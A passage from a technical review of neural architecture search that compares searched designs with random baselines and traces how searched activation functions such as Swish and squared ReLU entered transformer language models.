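Yu and colleagues used an even weaker baseline. They ran each search with ten different seeds and compared its average result with the average of ten random architectures, one per seed, with no selection among them. On Penn Treebank, the random cells averaged a perplexity of 60.1, compared with 59.9 for ENAS, 60.6 for DARTS and 62.0 for NAO. On CIFAR-10, the searches averaged 96.6% to 96.9% accuracy and the random cells about 96.5%.

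"Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search" concludes that the search methods it tests perform about the same as random sampling. That is slightly too harsh for CIFAR-10, where ENAS and NAO did significantly better in the paper's own tests. Still, they gained less than half a percentage point over random sampling, which requires no search.

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with eight methods on five image datasets. For each method they trained eight searched networks and eight random networks from the same space with the same training recipe, and they reported the relative improvement

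RI = 100 × (searched accuracy − random accuracy) / random accuracy

The searched networks did worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset. Only one method, P-DARTS, beat the random networks on all five datasets, by 0.2% to 1.2%. The largest gain from search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points, while changing the training recipe moved the accuracy of random DARTS networks by more than 3 points. With the best recipe, the best of eight random networks reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the record at the time.

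Anyone with the compute for a search could instead train several random networks and keep the best, so a search method is worth running only if it beats the average random network by a clear margin.

### What the search spaces already contain

Random draws did so well because researchers had built these spaces out of parts they knew worked. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random cells from the DARTS space. The worst scored 96.18%, the best 97.56%, and the average was 97.03% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The published DARTS result, 97.24%, is less than one standard deviation above that average. Changing only the random seed shifted a network's accuracy by 0.13 points on average, so the differences between cells in this space are not much larger than the noise.

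They also deliberately made the search space worse by replacing its efficient convolutions with plain ones, including an 11×11 filter. The accuracy of random cells fell by only 0.18 points. The hand-chosen number of cells in the stack mattered much more than the operations inside them. The hand-designed outline of the cell seems to account for most of the accuracy.

Tabulated benchmarks show how close random search can get to the best architecture in a search space. NAS-Bench-101 lists the CIFAR-10 accuracy of 423,624 image cells. Yu and colleagues report that the best cell scores 95.06% and the one ranked 4,610th scores 94.04%. A sample of 300 random cells has a 95% chance of including one from the top 1% (4,236 cells), so anyone who could score the sample accurately would very likely get within about one point of the best cell. The remaining point is hard to gain, and part of it may be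 luck, since the highest of 423,624 noisy scores is probably too high.

Yu and colleagues estimated each weight-sharing method's chance of beating random search from the rank of the best cell it found in ten runs. Their figures match the chance that this cell beats the best of ten random cells. ENAS had a 7% chance, DARTS 24% and NAO 62%. NAO's final choice was always one of the random cells it had started with.

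Unlike the DARTS space, NAS-Bench-101 contains bad cells. Its cells average 90.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points. The bad cells do little harm to a random search, because it keeps only the best cell it samples and about 23% of the cells reach at least 92.5%.

Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, left the standard spaces altogether. They asked how well a network would do if its wiring came from a random process that nobody had designed for neural networks. Their best results came from the Watts–Strogatz model, a standard model in graph theory, which they used like this:

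1. Place 32 nodes in a ring and connect each one to its two nearest neighbours on either side.
2. Go round the ring and, with probability 0.75, move the far end of each connection to a random node.
3. Number the nodes in order and make every connection run from the lower number to the higher, so that data can flow in one direction.
4. Put the same convolution at every node, and use several such graphs in sequence as the stages of a network.

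"Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition" reports the average accuracy of five networks sampled from each version of its random wiring process, with no selection among the five. The only tuning was a small search over the one or two numbers that control each process. Among networks of phone-like size, the random networks averaged 74.7% on ImageNet, compared with 74.0% for NASNet-A, 74.5% for AmoebaNet-A and 73.1% for DARTS. AmoebaNet-C, a larger relative of AmoebaNet-A, scored 75.7%. At the size of ResNet-50, the random networks averaged 79.0%, compared with 77.1% for ResNet-50 itself. The ResNet-50 comparison is less even because the random networks had a quarter more weights and some extra regularisation.

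Networks from the same process had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 points, but the averages of different processes differed by as much as 3 points. Xie and colleagues therefore argue that the process, which people choose, matters more than which network is picked from it. They make the same argument about architecture search, saying that random search does well in the NASNet space because the rules people wrote for it, such as two inputs for every node, already exclude most bad networks. In their view, automated search has moved human design from individual networks to the rules that generate them.

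The rules of a search space sometimes include the results of earlier searches, too. The ProxylessNAS space, a popular search space for phone networks, fixes the number of filters in each layer at values close to those the MnasNet search found. When Bender and colleagues replaced these values with the usual rule of thumb of doubling the filters at regular intervals and searched again, the resulting networks were 1.0 to 1.5 points less accurate. Random draws from the original space therefore also benefit from the MnasNet search.

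### Larger spaces

Random search looks weaker in spaces that are less carefully prepared. The AmoebaNet study had already compared it with evolution and reinforcement learning on CIFAR-10. According to Elsken and colleagues, those two methods both reached an error of about 3.5%, and random search about 4%. Li and Talwalkar object that this random search had no early stopping.

Bender and colleagues, mostly at Google, wrote the most direct reply to the critics. They noted that most of the negative results came from small datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank, and from narrow search spaces. They built an improved weight-sharing search called TuNAS and tested it on ImageNet in three search spaces of networks for phones. TuNAS trains only the shared weights for the first quarter of the search. At first it also switches on extra filters and operations at random, so that all of them get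 trained. The random baseline drew only networks that ran within a millisecond of the target time. The table gives validation accuracy after 90 epochs.

| Search space | Number of networks | One random network | Best of 50 | Best of 250 | TuNAS | Best known design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | 10^21 | 74.1% | 75.4% | 75.6% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| ProxylessNAS with free filter counts | 10^28 | 72.1% | 74.6% | 74.8% | 76.4% | 76.2% |
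| Based on MobileNetV3 | 10^43 | 71.7% | 74.6% | 74.9% | 76.6% | 76.5% |

Random search with 250 networks scored 0.7 to 1.7 points lower than TuNAS despite using roughly ten times the compute, since one TuNAS search uses about as much as training 15 to 30 random networks. Going from 50 random networks to 250 added only 0.2 or 0.3 points. As the search space widened, the average network got worse but the best known one did not, so good networks became rarer.

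This is good evidence that a search strategy can matter, but the random baseline trained every network for the full 90 epochs, and early stopping would have narrowed the gap by an unknown amount. TuNAS also barely improved on existing designs. In the largest space, its network scored 75.4% on the test set after a longer search, compared with 75.3% for MobileNetV3.

Bender and colleagues also retrained MobileNetV2, the human-designed network that earlier searches for phone models had beaten. Its test accuracy rose from the published 72.0% to 73.3%, while MnasNet-B1, the searched network without squeeze-and-excitation, stayed at 74.5%. About half of the published gap between them therefore came from training settings. MobileNetV3 still had a clear lead, with 75.3% accuracy and about a quarter less time per image.

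Gains like these depend on the search space. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) compares search guided by shared weights with random search and evolution on equal time budgets. Weight sharing nearly always gave results close to those of one or the other. In one space where it helped, a single run had a 61% chance of beating a single run of random search. Random search fails badly in the sparsest spaces, which consist of whole programs rather than networks. None of the two million random programs sampled in the Lion work was as good as AdamW. In AutoML-Zero, a search for complete learning algorithms, evolution's lead over random search grew with the difficulty of the task.

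### Later reviews and current practice

Weight sharing remains in use despite the criticism because it takes little compute. *Automated Deep Learning* (2021), a review, concludes that the method is still popular even though researchers don't know how consistently sharing degrades the scores, and the fixes proposed so far lack theoretical analysis. The 2023 survey *Neural Architecture Search* attributes the difference between the two sets of results to the search space. Random search is very competitive in heavily engineered spaces with a high share of strong candidates, but weak in large and diverse ones.

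Some recent systems automate the design of the search space, which Xie and colleagues considered the most important part. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), an AI planner writes the search space for a task as 10 to 20 slots with 4 to 8 alternatives each, which gives between a million and 10^18 candidates. An evolutionary search then fills the slots using at most 160 evaluations. Drawing 160 candidates at random would give an 80% chance of including one of the best 1%, so the gain from evolution depends on how good the planner's space is.

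The study includes a random-search baseline, but the two searches start from different candidates. The evolutionary search starts with 16: a seed design, ten variants that differ from it in one or two slots, and five random ones. The random search starts with 16 random candidates and no seed. Any difference between their results therefore combines the benefits of evolution and of starting from a design that may already be good.

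## Searches for language-model architectures

Zoph and Le also searched for recurrent cells for text, as did the later weight-sharing methods. But in 2017 another Google team published the transformer, a hand-designed architecture with no recurrence, and language modelling soon moved to it. A search on text now has to improve on the transformer, which is hard because many groups have kept refining it.

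### The transformer block

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes them through a stack of similar blocks. A block has two parts. The first, self-attention, lets each token collect information from the others. It computes a query q, a key k and a value v for every token, and gives token i the output

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ·vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

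where d is the length of the keys. Several such "heads" run side by side. The second part, the feed-forward layer, widens each token's list of numbers, applies an activation function and narrows the list again. A skip connection runs around each part, and a normalisation step keeps the numbers in a stable range.

The original transformer has an encoder, which reads a source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Most current language models have only a decoder, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) use as their baseline the design common to the open model families Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. Compared with the original, this design has simpler normalisation, attention heads that share keys and values in groups, and a SwiGLU feed-forward layer, in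 which one set of numbers multiplies another.

### The Evolved Transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) adapted the NASNet cell space so that it could represent the transformer exactly. Each candidate has an encoder cell of six blocks and a decoder cell of eight. Each block takes two inputs. The search chooses a normalisation, layer type, output width and activation function for each input, then chooses how to combine the two results. This gives about 7 × 10^115 possible networks.

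The researchers did little to narrow this space, and instead seeded the first population with the transformer. In small trial searches, the best networks averaged a perplexity of 4.50 when the population was seeded with the transformer and 5.23 when it was random. The transformer itself scored 4.75, so the searches that started from random populations ended up with something worse than the human design.

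*The Evolved Transformer* reports finding no proxy task that predicted translation quality, so the search ran on the full English-to-German task, where one model takes about ten hours to train on a TPU. To save compute, the search used "hurdles" to stop weak candidates early. The first 5,000 candidates trained for 60,000 steps, and their average score became the first hurdle. Later candidates that beat this score after 60,000 steps trained for another 60,000. After 5,000 more candidates, a second hurdle was added, and candidates that passed it trained for a further 120,000 steps. More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates did not pass the first hurdle. The search took 979 million training steps, compared with the 3.6 billion it would have taken without hurdles.

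The winning design adds wide convolutions, which mix neighbouring tokens, on parallel branches in the earlier part of each transformer block. It leaves the later part almost unchanged. The table compares the design with the transformer on English-to-German translation, using BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Weights (transformer / Evolved Transformer) | Transformer | Evolved Transformer |
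|---|---|---|
| 7.0 / 7.2 million | 21.3 | 22.0 |
| 45.8 / 47.9 million | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| 61.1 / 64.1 million | 27.7 | 28.2 |
| 124.8 / 131.2 million | 28.5 | 28.9 |
| 210.4 / 221.7 million | 28.8 | 29.0 |

The gain shrinks from 0.7 points to 0.2 as the networks grow, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.1 to 0.2. The gain looks much larger when measured by network size, since the Evolved Transformer with 131 million weights slightly beats the transformer with 210 million, using 37.6% fewer weights. The comparison is fairer than many because So and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules and gave each network the one that suited it. They also reported a record BLEU of 29.8 from the best of three runs of a deeper version, up from the previous record of 29.7 by a human-designed network.

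A much smaller search later found a network that performed about as well as the Evolved Transformer. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) presents DARTSformer, a search method related to DARTS that needed eight GPUs, whereas the Evolved Transformer's main search used 270 TPU chips. DARTSformer's network was slightly better than the Evolved Transformer in three of four runs.

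### A common test for transformer modifications

By 2021 researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the transformer, but the main language models used few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) reimplemented more than 40 of them in one Google codebase to find out why (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*). Their baseline was an encoder-decoder transformer with 223 million weights and two small improvements that had become common. Where they could, they kept either the number of weights or the number of operations roughly constant, and they nearly always used the same hyperparameters.

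The researchers trained each variant on a large collection of web text for 524,288 steps, then on language understanding, summarisation and question answering. They also trained each one from scratch on English-to-German translation. To measure noise, they repeated the first eighth of the web-text training five times.

Most of the architecture changes tested in the study did not help. The ones that did were mostly small changes (a gated feed-forward layer such as SwiGLU, or a simpler normalisation), changes that made the model larger or slower, or changes that came from the codebase the study used.

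The Evolved Transformer was the only complete searched architecture in the set. Its final loss was 1.863, worse than the baseline's 1.838, and the gap early in training was many times the noise. It scored 26.58 on translation, the task it was searched on, against the baseline's 26.62, so its original gain there had disappeared. It did better than the baseline on language understanding (73.67 against 71.66) and slightly better on question answering. On summarisation it scored only 10.76, against 17.78. Two unrelated variants had almost the same low score, so a failure in fine-tuning may be a better explanation than the architecture. The Evolved Transformer used 11% fewer operations per step than the baseline but completed 12% fewer steps per second. EfficientNet showed the same mismatch between operation counts and speed.

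The fixed hyperparameters may have hurt the searched design, which had worked better with a different learning-rate schedule in its own paper. Narang and colleagues tested this objection on another design, the Universal Transformer, which applies one block repeatedly. Only two of 25 new configurations beat its first result, and none matched the baseline. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and the six who replied confirmed it was correct. They concluded that improvements to the transformer often don't carry over from one implementation or task to another. A searched design is especially prone to this problem because the search tunes it to one codebase and one task.

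### Primer

The next Google search, *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021), covered programs rather than arrangements of known layers. Each candidate is a short TensorFlow program that defines a decoder block using basic operations such as addition, logarithm and matrix multiplication. Self-attention is not among these operations, but a program can build it from them. The space is so open that 78% of random programs as long as the transformer could not train for more than five minutes before becoming numerically unstable. Here too, the researchers started the population from copies of the transformer.

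Regularized evolution then evaluated about 25,000 programs, using hurdles to stop the weak ones early. Each program's score was its perplexity on a standard text benchmark after a fixed 24 hours of training on a TPU. A change that doubles the time per step can therefore improve the score if it cuts the number of steps needed to a third. The two best changes the search found slow each step but reduce the number of steps enough to shorten training overall.

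The winning program mixed helpful, useless and harmful changes. One multiplied some numbers by −1.12 to no effect. Another shared weights between queries and keys, which usually made the model worse. A much wider feed-forward layer helped small models more than large ones. The researchers removed changes one at a time in two codebases to see which ones mattered. Two gave reliable gains: squaring the output of the ReLU activation function, and adding a small convolution after the query, key and value projections, so that each also draws on the two preceding tokens. The researchers recommended a plain transformer with just these two changes, called Primer-EZ, as a starting point for others.

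The best-known claim about Primer is that it matches T5, a Google language model, with 4.2 times less training compute. T5 was already an outdated baseline. The researchers also trained "T5++", which adds to T5 three changes that the transfer study had found helpful, including SwiGLU. All the models have about 537 million weights.

| Model | Perplexity reached | TPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Original T5 | 13.25 | 15,700 |
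| T5++ | 13.25 | 4,600 |
| Primer | 13.25 | 3,800 |
| T5++ | 12.69 | 16,500 |
| Primer | 12.69 | 8,300 |
| Primer | 12.35 | 17,300 |

Most of the 4.2-fold saving also comes from the known improvements. T5++ reaches the original model's perplexity with 3.4 times less compute, and Primer needs only 17% less than T5++. When T5++ is trained to its own limit, Primer matches it with half the compute. The saving grows with training time because, in a model of fixed size, the last small gains take the most compute. David So and colleagues warn that such comparisons can be "gamed" by training the baseline for longer than necessary, and say they copied a published training setup to avoid this. At nearly equal compute, Primer and T5++ differ by 0.34 perplexity, or about 3%.

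At 1.9 billion weights, Primer needed a third of the compute of a transformer similar to a small GPT-3, but this baseline lacked the T5++ improvements. With equal compute, Primer was better on 15 of 27 language tasks and worse on two. In encoder-decoder models, its changes did no better than the T5++ changes. Primer therefore did improve efficiency in its inventors' tests, and the gain held in three Google codebases without retuning, but it is at most a factor of two against a good baseline.

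More recently, Zhao and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent tested 19 modifications, most of them newer than the transfer study, in models with 1.2 billion weights, using the same data and settings. They scored each model by its average accuracy on 12 language tests. The scores of three baseline runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only two modifications were clearly better than the baseline, and training with one of them broke down at 3 billion weights with all three seeds. Squared ReLU gained 0.5 points, which was not significant after the correction.

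The change that failed at the larger size puts normalisation before attention and after the feed-forward layer. Primer's search had found much the same arrangement, which Primer's inventors thought helped only in some cases. A search that trains only small models cannot detect failures that appear only at larger sizes.

Their results also cast doubt on the way these searches score candidates. One modified model with a simpler formula for attention weights ended with a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's but scored 16 points lower on the language tests. The Evolved Transformer and Primer searches both ranked candidates by perplexity, which is the loss on a different scale, so they could have kept a candidate like this one.

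### Searches for cheaper serving

Most searches since 2024 have aimed to reduce the cost of serving a model, which recurs with every answer, while training is paid for once. When a transformer writes text, it caches the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and this cache grows with the length of the text and takes up scarce memory. Some newer layers, such as Mamba, keep a fixed-size summary instead. Hybrid models mix these layers with attention, and search is well suited to choosing the mixture.

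*STAR* (Thomas, Parnichkun and colleagues, 2024), from Liquid AI, uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for language-model architectures. Its search space can include attention, recurrent layers, convolutions and feed-forward layers because all of them multiply the input by a matrix that may depend on the input. The search encodes each layer as five digits: one for its type, two for which other layers it shares weights with and how, and two for which layers it shares intermediate results with and how. A 24-layer model is a string of 120 digits, so the algorithm can cut, recombine and mutate these strings, then repair any that are invalid.

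The search evolved 16 models over 18 generations. Each model had about 125 million weights and was trained on 1.3 billion tokens. When perplexity was the only goal, the best designs averaged 51.0% on five language tests, compared with 49.5% for a human-designed hybrid and 48.8% for an improved transformer. About two thirds of the lead over the hybrid came from one test, a set of science questions. On another test, all the models scored close to 50%, which is what guessing would give.

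The researchers got a more useful result by searching for designs with both low perplexity and a small memory cache. They scaled one of these designs up to about a billion weights.

| Model | Perplexity | Average accuracy | Cache at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved transformer | 5.9 | 57.4% | 805 MB |
| Human-designed hybrid | 5.7 | 59.0% | 136 MB |
| STAR design | 5.7 | 59.0% | 86 MB |

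After equal training, the searched model is no better in quality than the human-designed hybrid, but its cache is 37% smaller. The hybrid's cache was already five sixths smaller than the transformer's. Thomas and colleagues compared three evolutionary algorithms with one another but not with random search, so it isn't clear how much of the 37% reduction required evolution.

NVIDIA's searches mostly start from an already trained model. *Puzzle* (2024) uses distillation, in which a smaller network learns to imitate a larger one. It trains alternative versions of each block, which use less compute, to reproduce the original block's output. It then scores them and solves for the best combination that fits a given chip's limits on memory and speed. Jet-Nemotron (Gu, Hu et al., 2025) uses "post neural architecture search", which keeps much of a trained transformer fixed and looks for replacements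 for the attention layers that use less compute. Both methods avoid training every candidate from scratch, which makes search practical for large models. But the final model inherits what the original learned, so its quality is weak evidence of how well the new architecture would do if it started from random weights with the same compute.

*Nemotron-Flash* (2025) uses a search to choose low-latency architectures for small hybrid models. A second search, for the best quality at a given size, produced a model with perplexity more than 0.74 lower than all the 500-million-weight baselines, though models of equal size may differ in training compute. *LLMForge* (2026) extends hardware-aware search to language models on several kinds of small devices.

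The newest example, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (October 2026), describes a model for personal computers that NVIDIA compressed from a larger one. Compression reduced the total from 120 billion weights to 74 billion, and the number active for any one token from about 12 billion to 9 billion. The method is called Star Elastic and is unrelated to Liquid AI's STAR.

1. Turn the memory limit into a target number of weights, taking into account the precision of the numbers, the length of the text and how many requests run at once.
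2. Reorder the parts of the parent model in a way that leaves its output unchanged, so that masks can switch parts off.
3. Train a small "router" that decides which parts to keep, under a penalty for missing the target size.
4. Train the remaining weights at the same time to imitate the parent. The size penalty affects only the router.

At about two bits per weight, 74 billion weights take up roughly 19 GB, which leaves some room for the cache on a 24 GB graphics card.

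### Searched designs in released models

The Evolved Transformer was used in one prominent system, Google's research chatbot Meena. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) reports that Meena, with 2.6 billion weights, reached a perplexity of 10.2, compared with 10.7 for the largest ordinary transformer the team trained. Both models were trained for the same number of steps, but not necessarily with the same compute. The design did not become standard. Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral share a block that people designed and refined, and its only component with a history in automated search is Swish, the activation function inside SwiGLU.

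Search has been more successful at compressing existing models. The architecture of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt came directly from a search, and NVIDIA offers the model in file formats commonly used to run models locally. The parent model still determines most of the architecture, including the number of specialised sub-networks each token uses, which the search could not change.

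## Searched activation functions

Swish, the only component of the standard language-model block found by automated search, came from Google Brain in 2017. An activation function is a much smaller search target than an architecture. It is a short formula, so candidates are quick to generate, and an engineer can adopt a good one by changing a line of code.

### Five activation functions

Without an activation function, a layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Two such layers in a row can be replaced by one. For example, if the first triples a number and the second doubles it, a single layer can multiply it by six. An activation function between the layers prevents this, which makes depth useful.

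The table gives the five functions relevant here and their values at 2 and −2. In the formulas, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x.

| Function | Formula | At x = 2 | At x = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 2 | 0 |
| GELU | x·Φ(x) | 1.95 | −0.05 |
| Swish (with β = 1) | x·σ(βx) | 1.76 | −0.24 |
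| Squared ReLU | max(0, x)² | 4 | 0 |
| SwiGLU (with v = 2) | Swish(x)·v | 3.52 | −0.48 |

ReLU was the usual choice in 2017. It outputs zero for every negative input, so a unit with a negative input passes back no gradient. GELU and Swish are smooth functions similar to ReLU, but as the input becomes more negative, their output dips slightly below zero and then flattens out toward it. Unlike the others, SwiGLU takes two numbers, x and v, which the layer computes from the same input with different weights. The first acts as a gate that controls how much of the second gets through.

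### The 2017 search

Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, built every candidate from one or more copies of a "core unit":

1. Take two inputs, each of them x or the result of an earlier unit.
2. Pass each one through a unary function, which takes one number. The list had about two dozen, including x itself, −x, x², sin(x), tanh(x), max(x, 0) and βx, where β is a number that the network learns during training.
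3. Combine the two results with a binary function, such as a sum, a product, a maximum or σ(a)·b.

A single unit allows about 6,000 combinations, so the researchers could try them all. Several units allow around 10^12, so for those they used a reinforcement-learning controller like the one in Zoph and Le's architecture search. They scored each candidate function by putting it into a 20-layer ResNet, training the network on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps and recording the validation accuracy.

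Simple functions beat complicated ones, and the best needed only one or two units. Most of the best also used the raw input x in the final step. Swish needs a single unit, with βx and x as the unary functions and σ(a)·b as the binary one. The researchers had therefore put multiplication by a sigmoid into the search space themselves, and the search showed that this combination beat the others.

Ramachandran and colleagues then tried eight of the new functions in three larger CIFAR-10 networks. Swish gained 0.7 points over ReLU in a 164-layer ResNet and at most 0.2 in the other two. On ImageNet they tried three learning rates for each activation function and kept the best rate, so ReLU got as much tuning as Swish. The table gives top-1 accuracy, using the median of three runs for Mobile NASNet-A and Inception-ResNet-v2.

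| Network | ReLU | Swish, β fixed at 1 | Swish, β learned | Best older alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 72.0% | 74.2% | 74.2% | 74.2% (PReLU) |
| Mobile NASNet-A | 73.6% | 74.7% | 74.9% | 74.7% (PReLU) |
| Inception-v3 | 78.4% | 78.7% | 78.7% | 78.7% (Softplus) |
| Inception-v4 | 79.2% | 79.3% | 79.3% | 79.6% (Softplus) |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 79.6% | 80.3% | 80.2% | 80.2% (Softplus) |

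Swish beat ReLU by 0.1 to 2.2 points, with the largest gains in the two networks meant for phones. Its main advantage was that it did well on every network. The better of two older functions, PReLU (a ReLU with a learned slope for negative inputs) and Softplus (log(1 + e^x)), did about as well as Swish on each network. This comparison favors the older functions, because nobody knows in advance which to pick. PReLU was 0.7 points worse than ReLU on Inception-v3, and Softplus was 0.6 points worse than Swish on MobileNet.

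### SiLU before Swish

With β fixed at 1, Swish is x·σ(x), which researchers had already proposed by hand. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, named it the Sigmoid Linear Unit, or SiLU. They derived GELU from dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's values to zero during training. If a unit keeps its input x with probability Φ(x) and zeroes it otherwise, its average output is x·Φ(x), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. SiLU replaces Φ with the sigmoid σ. They reported that SiLU did worse than GELU but usually better than ReLU.

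In February 2017, eight months before the search results came out, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya proposed the same function for reinforcement learning in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*. Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge that Swish with β = 1 is the same as this unit. PyTorch's *SiLU* page credits the GELU paper with coining the name and lists the other two papers as later experiments.

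The search therefore rediscovered a known function. Its contributions were the learned β and much wider testing. In the table above, learning β changed accuracy by only −0.1 to +0.2 points. The wider Swish family was also close to existing work, because Hendrycks and Gimpel had suggested x·σ(1.702x), which is Swish with β = 1.702, as a fast approximation to GELU.

The overview *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) calls Swish the first activation function to originate from an automated search, but credits Elfwing and colleagues with the β = 1 case. Their formula appeared in a reinforcement-learning paper, which gave designers of image networks little reason to switch, so the wide testing of Swish still mattered. The EfficientNets used Swish, and MobileNetV3 used a fast approximation of it.

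Hendrycks and Gimpel found that GELU did better than SiLU, while Ramachandran and colleagues found that SiLU did better than GELU on all five ImageNet networks, by 0.1 to 1.0 points. Each group's tests favored the function it preferred, so a difference of this size probably depends on the set-up.

### Gated layers in language models

Swish entered language models through a change that someone made by hand. Dauphin and colleagues had introduced the gated linear unit (GLU) in 2016 for language models built from convolutions. It multiplies two linear transformations of the input, after passing one of them through a sigmoid. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put several versions of it into the transformer's feed-forward layer, replacing the sigmoid with other functions. SwiGLU's layer computes

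(Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)·W₂

where W, V and W₂ are weight matrices and ⊗ multiplies two lists of numbers element by element. The ordinary layer has only two matrices, so Shazeer made the gated ones a third narrower, which kept the number of weights and the amount of computation the same. He trained each version once for 524,288 steps on filling gaps in web text. Lower loss is better.

| Feed-forward layer | Gated? | Final loss |
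|---|---|---|
| Swish | No | 1.683 |
| GELU | No | 1.679 |
| ReLU | No | 1.677 |
| GLU (sigmoid gate) | Yes | 1.663 |
| Bilinear (no activation function) | Yes | 1.648 |
| ReGLU (ReLU gate) | Yes | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU (Swish gate) | Yes | 1.636 |
| GEGLU (GELU gate) | Yes | 1.633 |

On its own, Swish was no better than ReLU here, so the result of the 2017 search did not carry over to this transformer. Most of SwiGLU's gain comes from the gate. The bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear transformations together without an activation function, achieves 0.029 of SwiGLU's 0.041 improvement over ReLU. Using Swish in the gate instead of ReLU adds 0.009. That could easily be noise, since the losses of four SwiGLU models that Shazeer trained for an eighth as long had a standard deviation of 0.010. GEGLU, which uses the hand-designed GELU, did at least as well as SwiGLU.

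The pattern was similar when Shazeer fine-tuned the models on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. ReLU averaged 72.8, ungated Swish 72.4, GEGLU 74.0 and SwiGLU 74.6. An earlier study had measured a standard deviation of 0.4 between runs. Shazeer offered no explanation for the benefit of gating and attributed it to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) described the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

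Developers adopted the gated layers anyway. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) called SwiGLU the most widely used variant in recent models, and Google's PaLM, Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen use it. Google's Gemma has a block that is otherwise much the same but uses GEGLU. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) examines T5-v1.1, which also uses GEGLU. Swish is therefore the most widely adopted result of any search so far, but a model's designers could replace it with GELU with little or no loss in performance.

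### Squared ReLU

Primer's search, which evolved whole transformer programs, found squared ReLU in 2021. Squared ReLU is a rectified polynomial, a type of function that mathematicians and machine-learning researchers had already studied, but So and colleagues believed they were the first to show that such functions help in transformers. The search could reach squared ReLU with one mutation because the starting program already contained ReLU and squaring was one of the basic operations.

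Squared ReLU is a special case of the gated layer ReGLU, which computes max(0, a)·b, where a and b come from two weight matrices. If the matrices are identical, then a = b and the result is max(0, a)², so squared ReLU keeps the multiplication without the extra matrix. It did better than both ReGLU and SwiGLU in the researchers' own comparison on web text.

So and colleagues call squared ReLU the most effective of Primer's changes, but they don't quantify its share of the gain. They tested each change alone and show the results only in a chart. The closest they come to a breakdown is a comparison of small models on the search task. The plain transformer reached a perplexity of 35.44, adding Primer's small convolution lowered it to 34.26, and adding squared ReLU as well lowered it to 33.53. Squared ReLU supplied 0.73 of the 1.91 points, or 38%. The convolution alone matched the plain transformer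 with 1.76 times less compute, and both changes together matched it with 2.34 times less. Squared ReLU's share depends on the order in which the changes are added, and might be larger if it came first.

Synthesizer is a transformer variant that does not compute attention by comparing queries with keys. Squared ReLU alone cut the compute Synthesizer needed to match its baseline by a factor of 1.74 after about 525,000 steps and 1.96 after a million. Both Primer changes together cut the ordinary transformer's compute by factors of 1.71 and 1.90. The models differ too much for a direct comparison, but changing only the activation function can clearly save a lot of compute over a ReLU baseline.

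Squared ReLU's advantage is much smaller when the baseline is SwiGLU. In models with 110 million weights trained on web text, a transformer with both Primer changes, squared ReLU and a convolution, reached a perplexity of 19.83, while a transformer with SwiGLU and simpler normalisation reached 20.03 with the same compute. That 1% gap includes the effect of the convolution. In the Tencent comparison, whose baseline used SwiGLU, squared ReLU's gain was not significant.

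Squared ReLU has seen some later use. Early record-holders in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2-sized model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, took it from the research literature. They added it alongside other changes, so the record times don't isolate its effect. The start-up Adept used it in Persimmon-8B in 2023, and NVIDIA used it in Nemotron-4 340B in 2024. Its simplicity helps in both the contest and these larger models, since it needs one fewer weight matrix than SwiGLU and no exponential function.

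### Searches run by language models

In the newest searches, language models propose the candidate functions. Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write programs and an automatic test scores them. The search started from ReLU alone and could consider any Python function whose output is the same size as its input, up to a limit on computation.

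The researchers scored candidates on how well small networks extrapolated, rather than on ordinary accuracy. Each network learned a simple mathematical function, such as a polynomial, a periodic function or an equation from physics. The program trained it on inputs in one range, such as 0 to 0.5, and tested it on another, such as 0.5 to 1.

Early in the search, the language models proposed GELU and Swish. This is weaker evidence of discovery than the 2017 result, because both functions are all over the literature that language models train on, and the comments in the generated code refer to GELU by name. Later candidates added a wave to a known function. The two most useful were

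GELUSine(x) = GELU(x) + 0.1·sin(x)

GELU-Sinc(x) = GELU(x)·(1 + sin(πx)/(2πx))

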